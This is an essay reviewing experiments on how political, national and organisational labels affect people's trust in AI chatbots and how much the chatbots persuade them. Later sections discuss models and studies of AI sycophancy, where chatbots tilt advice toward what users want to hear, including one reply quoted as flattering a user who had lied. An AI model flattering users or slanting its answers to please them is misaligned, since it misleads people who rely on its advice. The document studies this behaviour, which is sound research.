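*Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, found a similar pattern with a more useful comparison. Its first study gave 483 people either an assistant that shared their views on politics, race or gender, or one that presented itself as neutral. People judged the like-minded assistant more objective than the neutral one, and this judgement statistically accounted for the whole link between alignment and their willingness to let the AI make decisions. Conservatives responded especially strongly to alignment on politics and race.

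The comparison was with a neutral assistant, so the difference is an in-group gain, which few experiments on AI have measured. The gain may not come from loyalty, though. People who are sure they are right about abortion will tend to think that a system that agrees with them is accurate and that one that gives both sides equal weight is not. They could think this without seeing the system as a fellow conservative or liberal.

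Objectivity is closer to competence than to goodwill. Labeling a chatbot "American" changed only how much goodwill people attributed to it, so a political cue may affect a kind of trust that matters more for reliance than goodwill does.

The second study in *Artificial Ideologies* suggests caution about assuming that political alignment makes an AI more persuasive. In the study, 636 people talked with an aligned or a neutral AI, which then argued against their position on a zoning measure before they voted on it. Liberals who received the recommendation were less likely to support the measure, but conservatives' support did not change. If alignment made people easier to persuade, conservatives should have been at least as easy to persuade as liberals, since their judgements of the AI had depended more on alignment in the first study. The effect on liberals was also an effect of receiving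 the recommendation at all, so it does not show that an aligned AI persuades people better than a neutral one.

### Warnings that a chatbot favours the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison took the opposite approach by telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Every participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, using the same instructions regardless of what the participant had read beforehand.

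A quarter of the participants saw only a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased despite their developers' efforts. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The last group read a similar warning along with facts about Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman once compared Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. All of this was true, so Altman's record could make ChatGPT look hostile to either party.

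In the blank-screen group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how much smaller the drop was in each of the other groups. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What people read first | Persuasion lost (points) | 95% interval | As a share of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be biased in general | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 | 2% |
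| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 23% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party, with facts about Altman | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 | 28% |

The general caution had almost no effect, and the material about Altman added so little that the difference could be due to chance. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the misconception, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

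People might resist a hostile source by ignoring it, or by arguing with it. To find out which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative. They turned about 30 such comparisons per person into a score, using a model in which the probability that person A beats person B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two people's scores. A lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. They did the same for dismissiveness and also counted words.

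People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of being more dismissive or losing interest. So the cue made people put more effort into resisting the arguments, rather than letting them skip the arguments.

ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, so by that standard the warned participants ended up with less accurate beliefs. Their resistance would have protected them if ChatGPT had argued for the misconceptions instead. The experiment didn't test that case, so it can't show whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more stubborn.

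The warning lowered persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations and trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. But the trust question was about chatbots in general, and a single warning about ChatGPT could hardly change that trust much. In the experiment with "American" and "Chinese" chatbots, the label changed trust in the system's goodwill but not persuasion. The results may differ because a warning that a chatbot's politics skew its answers bears directly on an economic argument, whereas its country of origin may not. The experiment with country labels may also have been too small to detect an effect on persuasion, since with 403 people it would miss an effect of 0.22 about four times in ten.

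Nobody read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the 28% is only an out-group penalty. It is unclear how much of it comes from group membership, because a claim about skewed training data gives even a reader with no party loyalty a reason to doubt the answers. If loyalty were the main cause, the warnings should have had the largest effect on strong partisans and on people who dislike the other party most. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for either group, but with about 500 people in each condition, they could have detected only large differences of this kind.

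### Influence without a label

A system can also have an undisclosed political slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The bias came from hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*). Participants knew only that they would be talking with AI language models.

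One task concerned obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, asked the model about it and gave their opinion again. The liberal model reduced support for policies that conservatives usually favour by almost the same amount among Democrats and Republicans (coefficients of −0.85 and −0.79, compared with the neutral model). The conservative model likewise reduced support for policies that liberals usually favour (1.44 among Democrats and 1.42 among Republicans, where positive numbers mean a conservative shift). These coefficients are changes in log odds, so 1.4 means the odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high as with the neutral model.

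The parties differed in one comparison. The conservative model increased support for conservative policies among Democrats (0.98) but not clearly among Republicans (0.19), perhaps because Republicans already supported them. The liberal model did not increase either party's support for liberal policies more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model had already moved both parties toward those policies.

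In the other task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget among four areas. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model added 5.0 points to education and cut 6.6 from public safety. Most of these participants had chosen their original budget minutes earlier.

These results do not necessarily contradict the ideological fit effect, because Fisher and colleagues did not ask how much people trusted the model and gave no cue apart from its answers. Only 54% of those who talked with a biased model recognised the bias, and the others had no obvious reason to associate it with any party. The model also gave one-sided information about policies that many participants knew little about, which would sway most readers whoever had written it.

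The experiment is also too small to show that party makes no difference. The two estimates, 1.44 and 1.42, are reassuringly close, but that is partly luck. The 95% interval for the gap between them extends about one unit in either direction, so one party's odds could have shifted nearly three times as much as the other's.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who noticed the bias seemed to shift their views as much as those who did not. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted when they had read about a bias in advance. Timing may explain the difference, because someone who expects a hostile source can argue against it from the first message, while someone who notices the slant halfway through may already have accepted some of its points. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after the conversations, and they warn that their comparison is correlational and had limited statistical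 power.

### Choosing a side's fact-checker and believing it

Fact-checking gives a more direct measure of reliance, because a chatbot's verdict is either right or wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers on the model GPT-5.1. Each searched news outlets from its own side and was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets beforehand, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. They rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot, and then rated the headlines again.

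In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots. Trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when the chatbot called it true, and trust in a false headline fell by an average of 0.78 points when the chatbot called it false. Both verdicts changed trust even when the chatbot came from the opposing political side. For true headlines, a chatbot from the participant's own side raised trust only slightly more (Cliff's δ = 0.11). This means if one rating change were drawn at random from the same-side checks and one from the opposite-side checks, the same-side change would be 11 percentage points more likely to be the larger of the two than the smaller.

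The chatbot's politics mattered more when the headline itself was unwelcome. In the statistical model for true headlines, each extra point of perceived political distance between the participant and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

with distances measured on a seven-point political scale. The effect is about zero for a headline two points away. For one four points away, each extra point of distance from the chatbot reduced the gain by about 0.1. So a conservative reading a true story that helps Democrats was harder to convince if the fact-checker also seemed liberal. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. They did not find it in their second study either, but most participants there had picked a chatbot close to their own politics, which left little variation to study.

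Participants' choices of chatbot were much more partisan than their reactions. When free to choose, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so its outlets may have appealed to people partly for reasons other than politics.

Choosing a chatbot by its politics can lead to errors even if people judge both chatbots' answers in the same way. Across the two studies, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%. Participants also believed wrong verdicts. In the first study, when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, slightly more than a correct verdict would have raised it. A conservative who chose the right-leaning chatbot would therefore have distrusted a few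 more true headlines. The gap in accuracy reflects the outlets that the researchers assigned to each chatbot, so it does not show how real products compare.

The analysis did not test whether people are more willing to believe a wrong verdict from their own side. Wrong verdicts were so rare that such a test could probably have detected only a large difference.

### Separating the party from the position

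Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and its opinions separately in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and explain their position on it. Each person then discussed the issue with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

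The table compares each condition with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed. Satisfaction and willingness are on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Satisfaction with the discussion | Trust in AI afterwards | Willingness to discuss politics with that party's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.26 | −0.82 |

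Satisfaction depended mostly on agreement. A disagreeing chatbot scored about 0.62 points lower than an agreeing one, averaged over the two parties. A chatbot with the other party's label scored only about 0.10 points lower than one with the participant's own party's label, averaged over the two positions. The 0.62-point difference probably understates the effect of disagreement, because the chatbots were so polite that only 54% of people in the own-party disagreement condition realised the chatbot mostly disagreed with them.

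Party had a large effect on participants' willingness to talk politics and position had a small one, the opposite of the pattern for satisfaction. But this question was about the people the chatbot represented. The result shows that participants noticed the party label and cared about it, so inattention is a less likely explanation for the label's small effect on satisfaction.

Trust in AI followed neither pattern. It was highest after talking with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party, as the ideological fit effect predicts, but lowest when the label and the opinion did not match. The participant's own party label raised trust by 0.45 points when the chatbot agreed with them and lowered it by 0.24 points when it disagreed. Psychologists have found a similar effect between people, called the black sheep effect, in which people often judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly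 than an outsider with the same views.

Participants may instead have trusted AI less because they thought the mismatched chatbots represented their parties inaccurately. Before the conversation, Kim and colleagues had asked participants whether they trusted AI to represent fairly what people think. Anyone who still had that question in mind might trust AI less after talking to a chatbot that seemed like a poor imitation of a Republican. The trust analysis was also exploratory, and lower trust did not come with a measurable difference in persuasion. Participants' positions on their chosen issue did not become measurably more moderate or more extreme in any condition than in the others.

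Most studies of ideological fit in effect compare two of Kim and colleagues' four kinds of chatbot, one with the user's party label that agrees with the user and one with the opposing party's label that disagrees. Satisfaction differs by 0.71 points between these two, and the chatbot's position accounts for a little under nine-tenths of that gap, averaged over the two orders in which party and position can change. The gap in trust can't be meaningfully divided this way, because the party label's effect on trust depends on whether the chatbot agrees with the user.

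Shared opinions therefore probably account for most of the extra trust people express in politically like-minded systems. They also explain why such systems seem more objective, which is hard to explain by loyalty alone. Group membership still contributes something. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed only what people believed about ChatGPT, not its instructions, and the belief that it favoured the other party reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. Some of that reduction must reflect reasonable doubt about a biased source, so the part due to membership is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

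A chatbot with a party's branding but not its opinions may do worse than one with no party branding. Truth Search comes close to this case. A conservative who expects an ally and gets left-leaning answers is in much the same position as Kim and colleagues' participants whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them. Those participants had the least trust in AI.

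## National origin and shared branding

A machine's country of origin reveals much less about its opinions than a party label does, so national labels should make it easier to separate the effect of group membership from the effect of agreement. But they bring other complications, such as stereotypes about a country's people and its engineering.

### A robot called Armin or Arman

In *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt reported an early experiment on robots' nationality. According to Jarrett's *Robot prejudice* (2012), 78 German students believed they were helping to improve a prototype robot. They all saw the same pictures, but half read that the robot was named Armin and came from Germany, while the rest read that it was named Arman, a typical Turkish name, and that a Turkish university had developed it.

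Students who read about Armin rated the robot as warmer and better designed. They also thought it had more of a mind, felt psychologically closer to it and were more willing to live with it. Because the pictures were identical, the design ratings suggest that a national cue can affect opinions of a machine's quality as well as its character. But the students never used the robot, and their liking its design doesn't show that they would accept its answers.

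The experiment cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of ethnic prejudice. Turks are the largest minority group in Germany, so the name Arman may have reminded students of people living in Germany rather than of a foreign country. Jarrett regrets that the researchers did not also measure prejudice against Turkish people. Every robot had a nationality, so the gap could be an in-group gain, an out-group penalty or both. With 39 students in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.64 or more, so its significant results may well exaggerate the true effects.

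### Debating an "American" or a "Chinese" chatbot

Liu and colleagues went further by having people talk to the system. Each of their 403 American participants discussed one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Participants first rated their agreement from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, with no neutral option. The chatbot, called either DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI, then argued the opposite side.

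On average, participants moved 10.4 points towards the chatbot's position (d = 0.59). The national label did not significantly affect how far they moved. Its only reliable effect was the gap in human-like trust before the conversation (95% interval from about d = 0.06 to 0.46).

If national pride caused the gap in human-like trust, the gap should have been widest among the proudest participants. Liu and colleagues measured collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive investment in the greatness of one's group, and found about the same gap among people with high and low scores. High scorers changed their minds a little less than others, but they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one. This is only mild evidence against social identity theory as an explanation of the gap, because people can be attached to their country without being defensive about it.

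The transcripts showed no hidden resistance. A language model that didn't know which label participants had seen rated the position in each of their 1,209 messages. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position at much the same rate under the American and Chinese labels, and conceded points about equally often. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, four in the American condition and six in the Chinese one. Participants made slightly fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" chatbot (d = −0.23), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and showed slightly more anger towards it (d = 0.19). Neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the study could not show that they were negligible.

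Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its position, while those with more human-like trust moved less. This pattern is hard to interpret, but Liu and colleagues suggest that a person who thinks a foreign machine is sincere may conclude that it is sincerely committed to its makers' values. The pattern appeared in only one of four groups, with about a hundred people in it, and in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

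### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

Liu and colleagues used two methods, equivalence tests and Bayes factors, to check whether the label really had no effect on persuasion.

The equivalence test used their limit of d = 0.28 in either direction. If the data would be surprising if the true effect were +0.28, and also if it were −0.28, researchers conclude that the effect lies between the two limits. For attitude change, the larger of the two p-values was 0.037, which narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold. If the label really had an effect of 0.28, the study would produce a result this far below it less than 4% of the time.

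That limit is generous, at about 4.9 points on this experiment's 100-point scale, or nearly half of the 10.4 points by which the average participant moved. The test just about rules out a Chinese label halving a chatbot's persuasive power, but a reduction of a quarter or a third would still count as "equivalent to zero".

The published statistics imply a gap of about 1.8 points between the labels, with a 95% interval of plus or minus about 3.5 points. They don't show which label did better.

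A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For attitude change it was about 12, meaning the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour "no effect" by about 12 to 1. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10 as strong evidence.

However, a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. Liu and colleagues used a common approximation, which for a comparison like this is close to

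√n × e^(−t²/2)

where n is the number of participants and t is the observed difference divided by its standard error. With n = 403 and t ≈ 1.03, the result is about 12. Even a difference of exactly zero would give only about 20, which is the figure they report for functionality trust.

This formula implicitly assumes that if the label has any effect, it probably shifts attitudes by more than one standard deviation. Few people would expect a label to do that much. If the rival hypothesis instead predicts modest effects, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same data give a Bayes factor of only about 2. The published figure of 12 is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but the data only weakly count against a modest one.

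The transcripts provide somewhat better evidence. The positions people expressed shifted almost identically under the two labels, and the difference passed an equivalence test even with a stricter limit of 0.20. But the transcript ratings correlated only modestly with how much people said they had changed their minds.

### Why a party warning worked when a country label did not

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings of bias against a person's own party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by up to 28%. Some of the contrast with the national-label result may be due to chance, since that experiment could easily have missed a reduction of this size.

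If the contrast is real, the wording is the most likely reason. The partisan warnings stated the bias outright and made people more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The introduction to ZhengheAI was closer to an advertisement than a warning, and placed the model at "the forefront of technological achievement". Participants did not rate the "Chinese" chatbot as significantly less objective than the "American" one after talking to it, although an equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out a difference. People who read only that a chatbot is Chinese have to infer that it might be biased, and many may not.

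In other research, labels that identify a source without suggesting that it is biased have not reduced persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Attributing a message to AI or to a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most participants believed the label.

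A motive to deceive seems less important. The facts about Sam Altman gave readers a reason to suspect deliberate bias, but added little to the effect of the partisan warning. The description of ZhengheAI mentioned no motive, although some participants may have assumed one.

The topics may also have mattered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their topics set American interests against Chinese ones, and suggest repeating the experiment with trade or Taiwan. The economic beliefs in the partisan experiment were closer to the issues the parties usually dispute. Still, the warnings also worked on people whose mistaken belief went against their party's usual position, such as Republicans who supported rent control, so participants were not just defending party policy.

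Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that Americans may feel more immediate hostility towards the opposing party than towards China. This is plausible, although the partisan warnings did not clearly work better on people who particularly disliked the other party.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling all participants that a chatbot is Chinese and half of them that its training data lean towards Chinese state media. The chatbot would argue about tariffs with some participants and about social media with others. If only those told about the training data resist its arguments, the label itself has little effect on persuasion. If participants resist its arguments about tariffs even without that information, the topic is enough to make them suspicious.

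The experiment would also need a chatbot with no national label, which Liu and colleagues did not include, or one from a third country. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) used a partial substitute, attributing the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. In a separate experiment, messages that presented foreign technology as a threat made people feel less favorable toward a foreign AI system. This fits the idea that a warning has more effect than a label, though liking a system is different from being persuaded by it.

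### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Outside the laboratory, AI products with different national labels also differ in other ways. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic and an international AI product. Respondents rated ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on affective trust (an emotional bond with a system and a belief in its goodwill) and cognitive trust (confidence in its competence).

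The table shows average trust on a five-point scale. "Low" and "high" refer to people whose trust in government institutions is one standard deviation below or above the average.

| Kind of trust | Respondents | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | All | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.26 |
| Affective | Low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
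| Cognitive | All | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive | Low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |

As in the American experiment, the difference was larger for goodwill (d = 0.38) than for competence (d = 0.13). But all the respondents lived in China, and those who had little trust in the government barely favoured DeepSeek. Shared nationality alone therefore can't explain its advantage. People may trust DeepSeek because they trust the institutions that regulate it. People who trust the government may also identify more strongly with the nation, a possibility the analysis did not take into account.

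The two chatbots also differ in ways unrelated to belonging. DeepSeek specialises in processing Chinese and other languages, while people in mainland China need a virtual private network or an unofficial service to use ChatGPT. One question on affective trust was about whether the chatbot gave specific and empathetic responses. A chatbot that wrote better Chinese could score higher on this question even if nobody cared where it came from.

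Regulation affects what the products can discuss. A 2023 Chinese law requires AI-generated content to "uphold core socialist values", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, and DeepSeek has refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Research from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy found that DeepSeek's answers about world affairs reflected Chinese foreign policy. For example, it said the United States enforces a world order that mostly benefits itself. A user who trusts the two chatbots differently on such topics is responding to a real difference between them.

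A model's country of origin is an imperfect guide to its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared language models' answers to questions about values with those of Chinese and American people, and found that American values persist in Chinese models. A Chinese user who chooses a domestic chatbot because it seems to share their values could be mistaken.

*Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, describes interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese tools. People can prefer their own country's AI for different reasons. A teacher who used the Chinese chatbot Doubao reacted to group membership, saying it felt like "supporting our own team" and describing pride even if its performance was only similar. An office worker cared about accountability. She wanted her data to remain in China because she would know how to seek legal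 protection if something went wrong.

A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her data from the American government, but preferred ChatGPT when complaining about her university, because the Chinese government would not find out. Her nationality did not change, so her choice must have depended on who might read her messages. Researchers who asked her only which system she trusted more would not have learned this.

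People may also expect a domestic system to know more about their country. Across four studies, *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found that consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI system than from a foreign one when the content concerned their own country, but not when it concerned a foreign country. They preferred the domestic system because they believed it would handle domestic matters better. Loyalty alone should have favoured the domestic system on every subject. The advantage shrank when the foreign system made an effort to adapt to the local market. The finding also shows that a national cue can affect trust in a system's competence when local knowledge is relevant to the task, which it was not in debates about surveillance and social media.

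Many people who are wary of Chinese AI seem to worry about where their data goes. Jiang reports in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that 71% of American and 87% of EU survey respondents were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half would use them only on infrastructure outside China. A Chinese model hosted elsewhere is still Chinese, so these respondents appear to have little objection to its nationality as such.

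### A university's own chatbot

Employers and universities increasingly offer chatbots under their own names. They usually rent a model from a cloud provider and customise it, so an employee may see a familiar logo on a chatbot that uses much the same technology as a public one.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Bush and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of shared branding. It surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university whose own chatbot carries its logo and colours. The 116 who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT reported more trust in the university's chatbot. They also thought it gave them more privacy and reported fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) from it.

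This is what one would expect if branding made people less careful, but the study cannot show that it did. Respondents were not randomly assigned to a chatbot, and they might have used the two for different tasks. Besides looking different, the university's version offered a way to contact a human for help and showed its warning about false information only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT keeps one below the text box. People who see no warning while they work may check less and so notice fewer errors.

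Hannig and colleagues also point out that a customised chatbot's settings can affect how often it hallucinates. Users who notice fewer hallucinations may be overlooking them, or there may be fewer to notice. To find out which, an experimenter would have to put the same errors into both versions and count how many errors users catch in each.

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested the same AI assistant under the name of people's own employer, university, profession or church and under another organisation's name. A conference version of the German study, *Campus AI vs Commercial AI*, states that no earlier research had compared users' perceptions of customised and commercial chatbots. In *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*, Yang, Wang and Schaub surveyed 260 members of the University of Michigan about a university version and the commercial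 one, but a survey of real services can't isolate the effect of a name. *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a four-year randomised trial at an American public university, but the trial tested the chatbot service, not its branding.

Predictions about shared brands therefore have to rely on evidence about other cues. The blue team experiment suggests that an employer's logo would matter less than the outcome workers usually share with a chatbot at work. A church's chatbot is more like a political one, because members would expect it to share their beliefs and might trust it mainly for that reason. A professional body's name suggests expertise, so it could raise trust in the chatbot's competence even among people outside the profession.

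The effect of consumer brands is harder to predict. In a scenario experiment with 357 Chinese consumers, Karimi and Yuen found that national identity improved attitudes towards a brand and stated intention to buy, but they concluded that advertising that appeals to it was not enough on its own to increase sales. If AI is similar, people may express more enthusiasm for a chatbot from a favourite brand without relying on it much more.

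Trust in a brand also depends on what people think of the organisation behind it. Hannig and colleagues cite evidence that customers who trust a company trust its service chatbot more. Someone who suspects their employer of monitoring staff might trust the employer's chatbot less than a public one, much as the graduate student in Shanghai avoided DeepSeek when she had a complaint.

### What a logo leads people to assume

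Users may infer more from a logo than shared membership. If a hospital puts its name on a chatbot for its nurses, a nurse might conclude that the hospital will take responsibility for the chatbot's mistakes, that patient records will stay on the hospital's servers, or that the hospital's doctors have tested the answers. Any of these conclusions could be wrong, and each, if true, would justify a different kind of trust.

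If the records stay in the hospital, the nurse has good reason to enter confidential information, but that doesn't make what the chatbot says about a drug dose more believable. If the hospital accepts responsibility for errors, the nurse risks less by relying on the chatbot, but the patient is safer only if that responsibility leads the hospital to check the chatbot more carefully. Only the doctors' testing bears directly on whether the answer is right, and only for the kinds of question they tested.

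Misunderstandings about privacy can also cause harm. Hannig and colleagues cite Samsung employees who leaked company data through ChatGPT as an example of what can happen when people trust a system too much or have false expectations of privacy. An organisation's logo on its chatbot could create similar expectations even if the chatbot sends data to an outside provider.

An organisation could test how its logo affects trust by giving all its staff the same chatbot and randomly varying what appears on the screen. One group would see no logo, another the logo alone, and a third the logo with a short statement of what the organisation has tested and where the data goes. If staff who see only the logo share as much confidential information and accept as many wrong answers as those who have read the statement, they are probably assuming safeguards that nobody has promised.

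## When a shared group is evidence, and whether experience corrects the first impression

A nurse might trust her hospital's chatbot because she assumes the hospital's doctors have tested it, and she might be right. If hospitals usually test the systems they put their names on, a hospital's logo is evidence that a chatbot's answers are reliable. Experiments on group cues hold the system's performance constant, so any extra trust looks like a mistake. But outside the laboratory, systems from a person's own group may serve that person better than others do.

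### The case for trusting an in-group system

A defence of this kind of trust needs four claims:

1. Systems from the user's group tend to have some advantage, such as makers who share the user's aims, knowledge of local conditions, or a provider that local courts can hold to account.
2. That advantage makes their answers more reliable on the task at hand.
3. The cue shows which systems really have the advantage.
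4. The user has no better evidence, such as a record of the system's past answers.

If all four are true, a user who ignores the cue loses useful information. But any one of them can be false even when the others are true.

The office worker in Shanghai who wanted legal protection for her data had a sensible reason to prefer a local provider, because local courts can hold it accountable. The threat of fines gives a company a motive to find and fix its errors, but only those that somebody can notice and trace back to it. If the law punishes data leaks but not bad advice, a local provider may guard data carefully and still give no better answers than a foreign one.

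Local knowledge has similar limits. An assistant built in the user's country may know more about that country's tax rules, but there is no reason to expect it to know more about chemistry. The consumers who preferred domestic AI for domestic subjects, but not for foreign ones, seem to have made this distinction.

An adviser who wants the same outcome as the person asking gains nothing by misleading them. One who serves a rival government or party may slant their advice, and a listener who suspects this has to discount everything the adviser says, including the parts that are true. So people may be able to learn more from an adviser on their own side, depending on which aims the two share.

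### Advice that aims to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the user about a fact that matters to the user. The AI aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The second goal gives it a reason to tilt its answers towards what the user would like to believe. Someone who favours tariffs, for example, might get a rosier account of their effects than the evidence justifies.

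Users who understand this incentive can correct for the predictable part of the tilt. They still learn less, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Suppose a chatbot calls a policy "promising" whether the evidence for it is strong or only moderate. A reader who knows this can lower their expectations but can't tell how strong the evidence is. Users who underestimate the incentive do worse because they mistake political accommodation for information. Their preferences then distort their factual beliefs, which the model predicts will lead to polarisation.

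In this model, a system gives better advice when it shares the user's interest in being right, but concern for the user's feelings can make its advice worse. A questionnaire item about whether a system "likely cares about our well-being" does not distinguish between these two kinds of goodwill.

In the model, the distortion is also smaller when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and does most harm when they diverge, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber. A plausible reason is that someone who likes tariffs and already believes they work needs little reassurance, whereas someone who likes tariffs but suspects that they raise prices has more doubt for a comforting answer to ease. Better-informed users also receive more informative and less slanted advice. Two members of the same party could therefore get advice of quite different quality from the same chatbot,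 so neither could judge how much to trust it from a party label alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, study a related problem with a simpler model and an experiment. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the model, two users lean in opposite directions on some question, and the AI tilts its message towards each user's leaning. Each user subtracts the tilt they expect, then moves part of the way towards what is left. If the AI simply adds the tilt to its honest estimate, the gap between the users after the advice is

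(1 − w) × G + 2w × (b − e)

where G is the gap before the advice, w is the weight they give the AI relative to their own view, b is the actual tilt and e is the tilt they expect. The 2 is there because the tilt pushes the two users in opposite directions.

Suppose one user expects a policy to create 20,000 jobs and the other expects it to destroy 20,000, so they start 40,000 apart. Each gives the AI's estimate the same weight as their own, and the AI tilts its estimate by 10,000 jobs toward each user's view. They end up 20,000 apart if they expect the tilt and 30,000 apart if they don't. Only an unexpected tilt of more than 20,000 would leave them further apart than they started.

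In their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an AI more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring people's choices together, but the information in its advice generally outweighed this effect. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. The ordinary version's sycophancy was typical of leading models.

Other evidence suggests that users are poor at noticing bias. In a study quoted in Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, people rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones but saw both as equally neutral. One user asked about having lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". People may accept flattery more readily about their private lives than about a decision with a right answer, which could explain why the two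 studies found different user preferences.

Neither line of research is about group labels, but under the model, a label could do harm. People who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party expected its arguments to be slanted and were less persuaded by them. A label that puts a chatbot on the user's side could instead lead the user to expect less slant. If the chatbot is also sycophantic, the user would then treat its agreement as evidence when they should discount it.

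### How informative a cue is

Cue validity is how much more often reliable systems carry a cue than unreliable ones. Suppose half of the assistants on sale are reliable enough for some job, and 60% of the reliable ones carry a national quality mark but only 20% of the others do. The ratio is 3, so seeing the mark multiplies the odds that an assistant is reliable by 3. The odds rise from even to 3 to 1, which means an assistant with the mark has a 75% chance of being reliable.

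Now suppose the mark is only a flag on the home page, which anyone can add. The makers of unreliable assistants see that it attracts customers and start using it as often as the makers of reliable ones. The ratio falls to 1, and the flag is no longer evidence either way. The ratio could even fall below 1, since a company with a poor product needs a flag more than a company with a good one. If 90% of unreliable assistants carry the flag and 60% of reliable ones do, an assistant with a flag has a 40% chance of being reliable.

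Most of the cues in experiments on AI are easy to produce. A developer can give a chatbot a regional accent, a team name or a political personality with a few lines of instructions, whatever the quality of its answers. Trusting those who talk like oneself may therefore fail completely with machines, even if it works well among neighbours.

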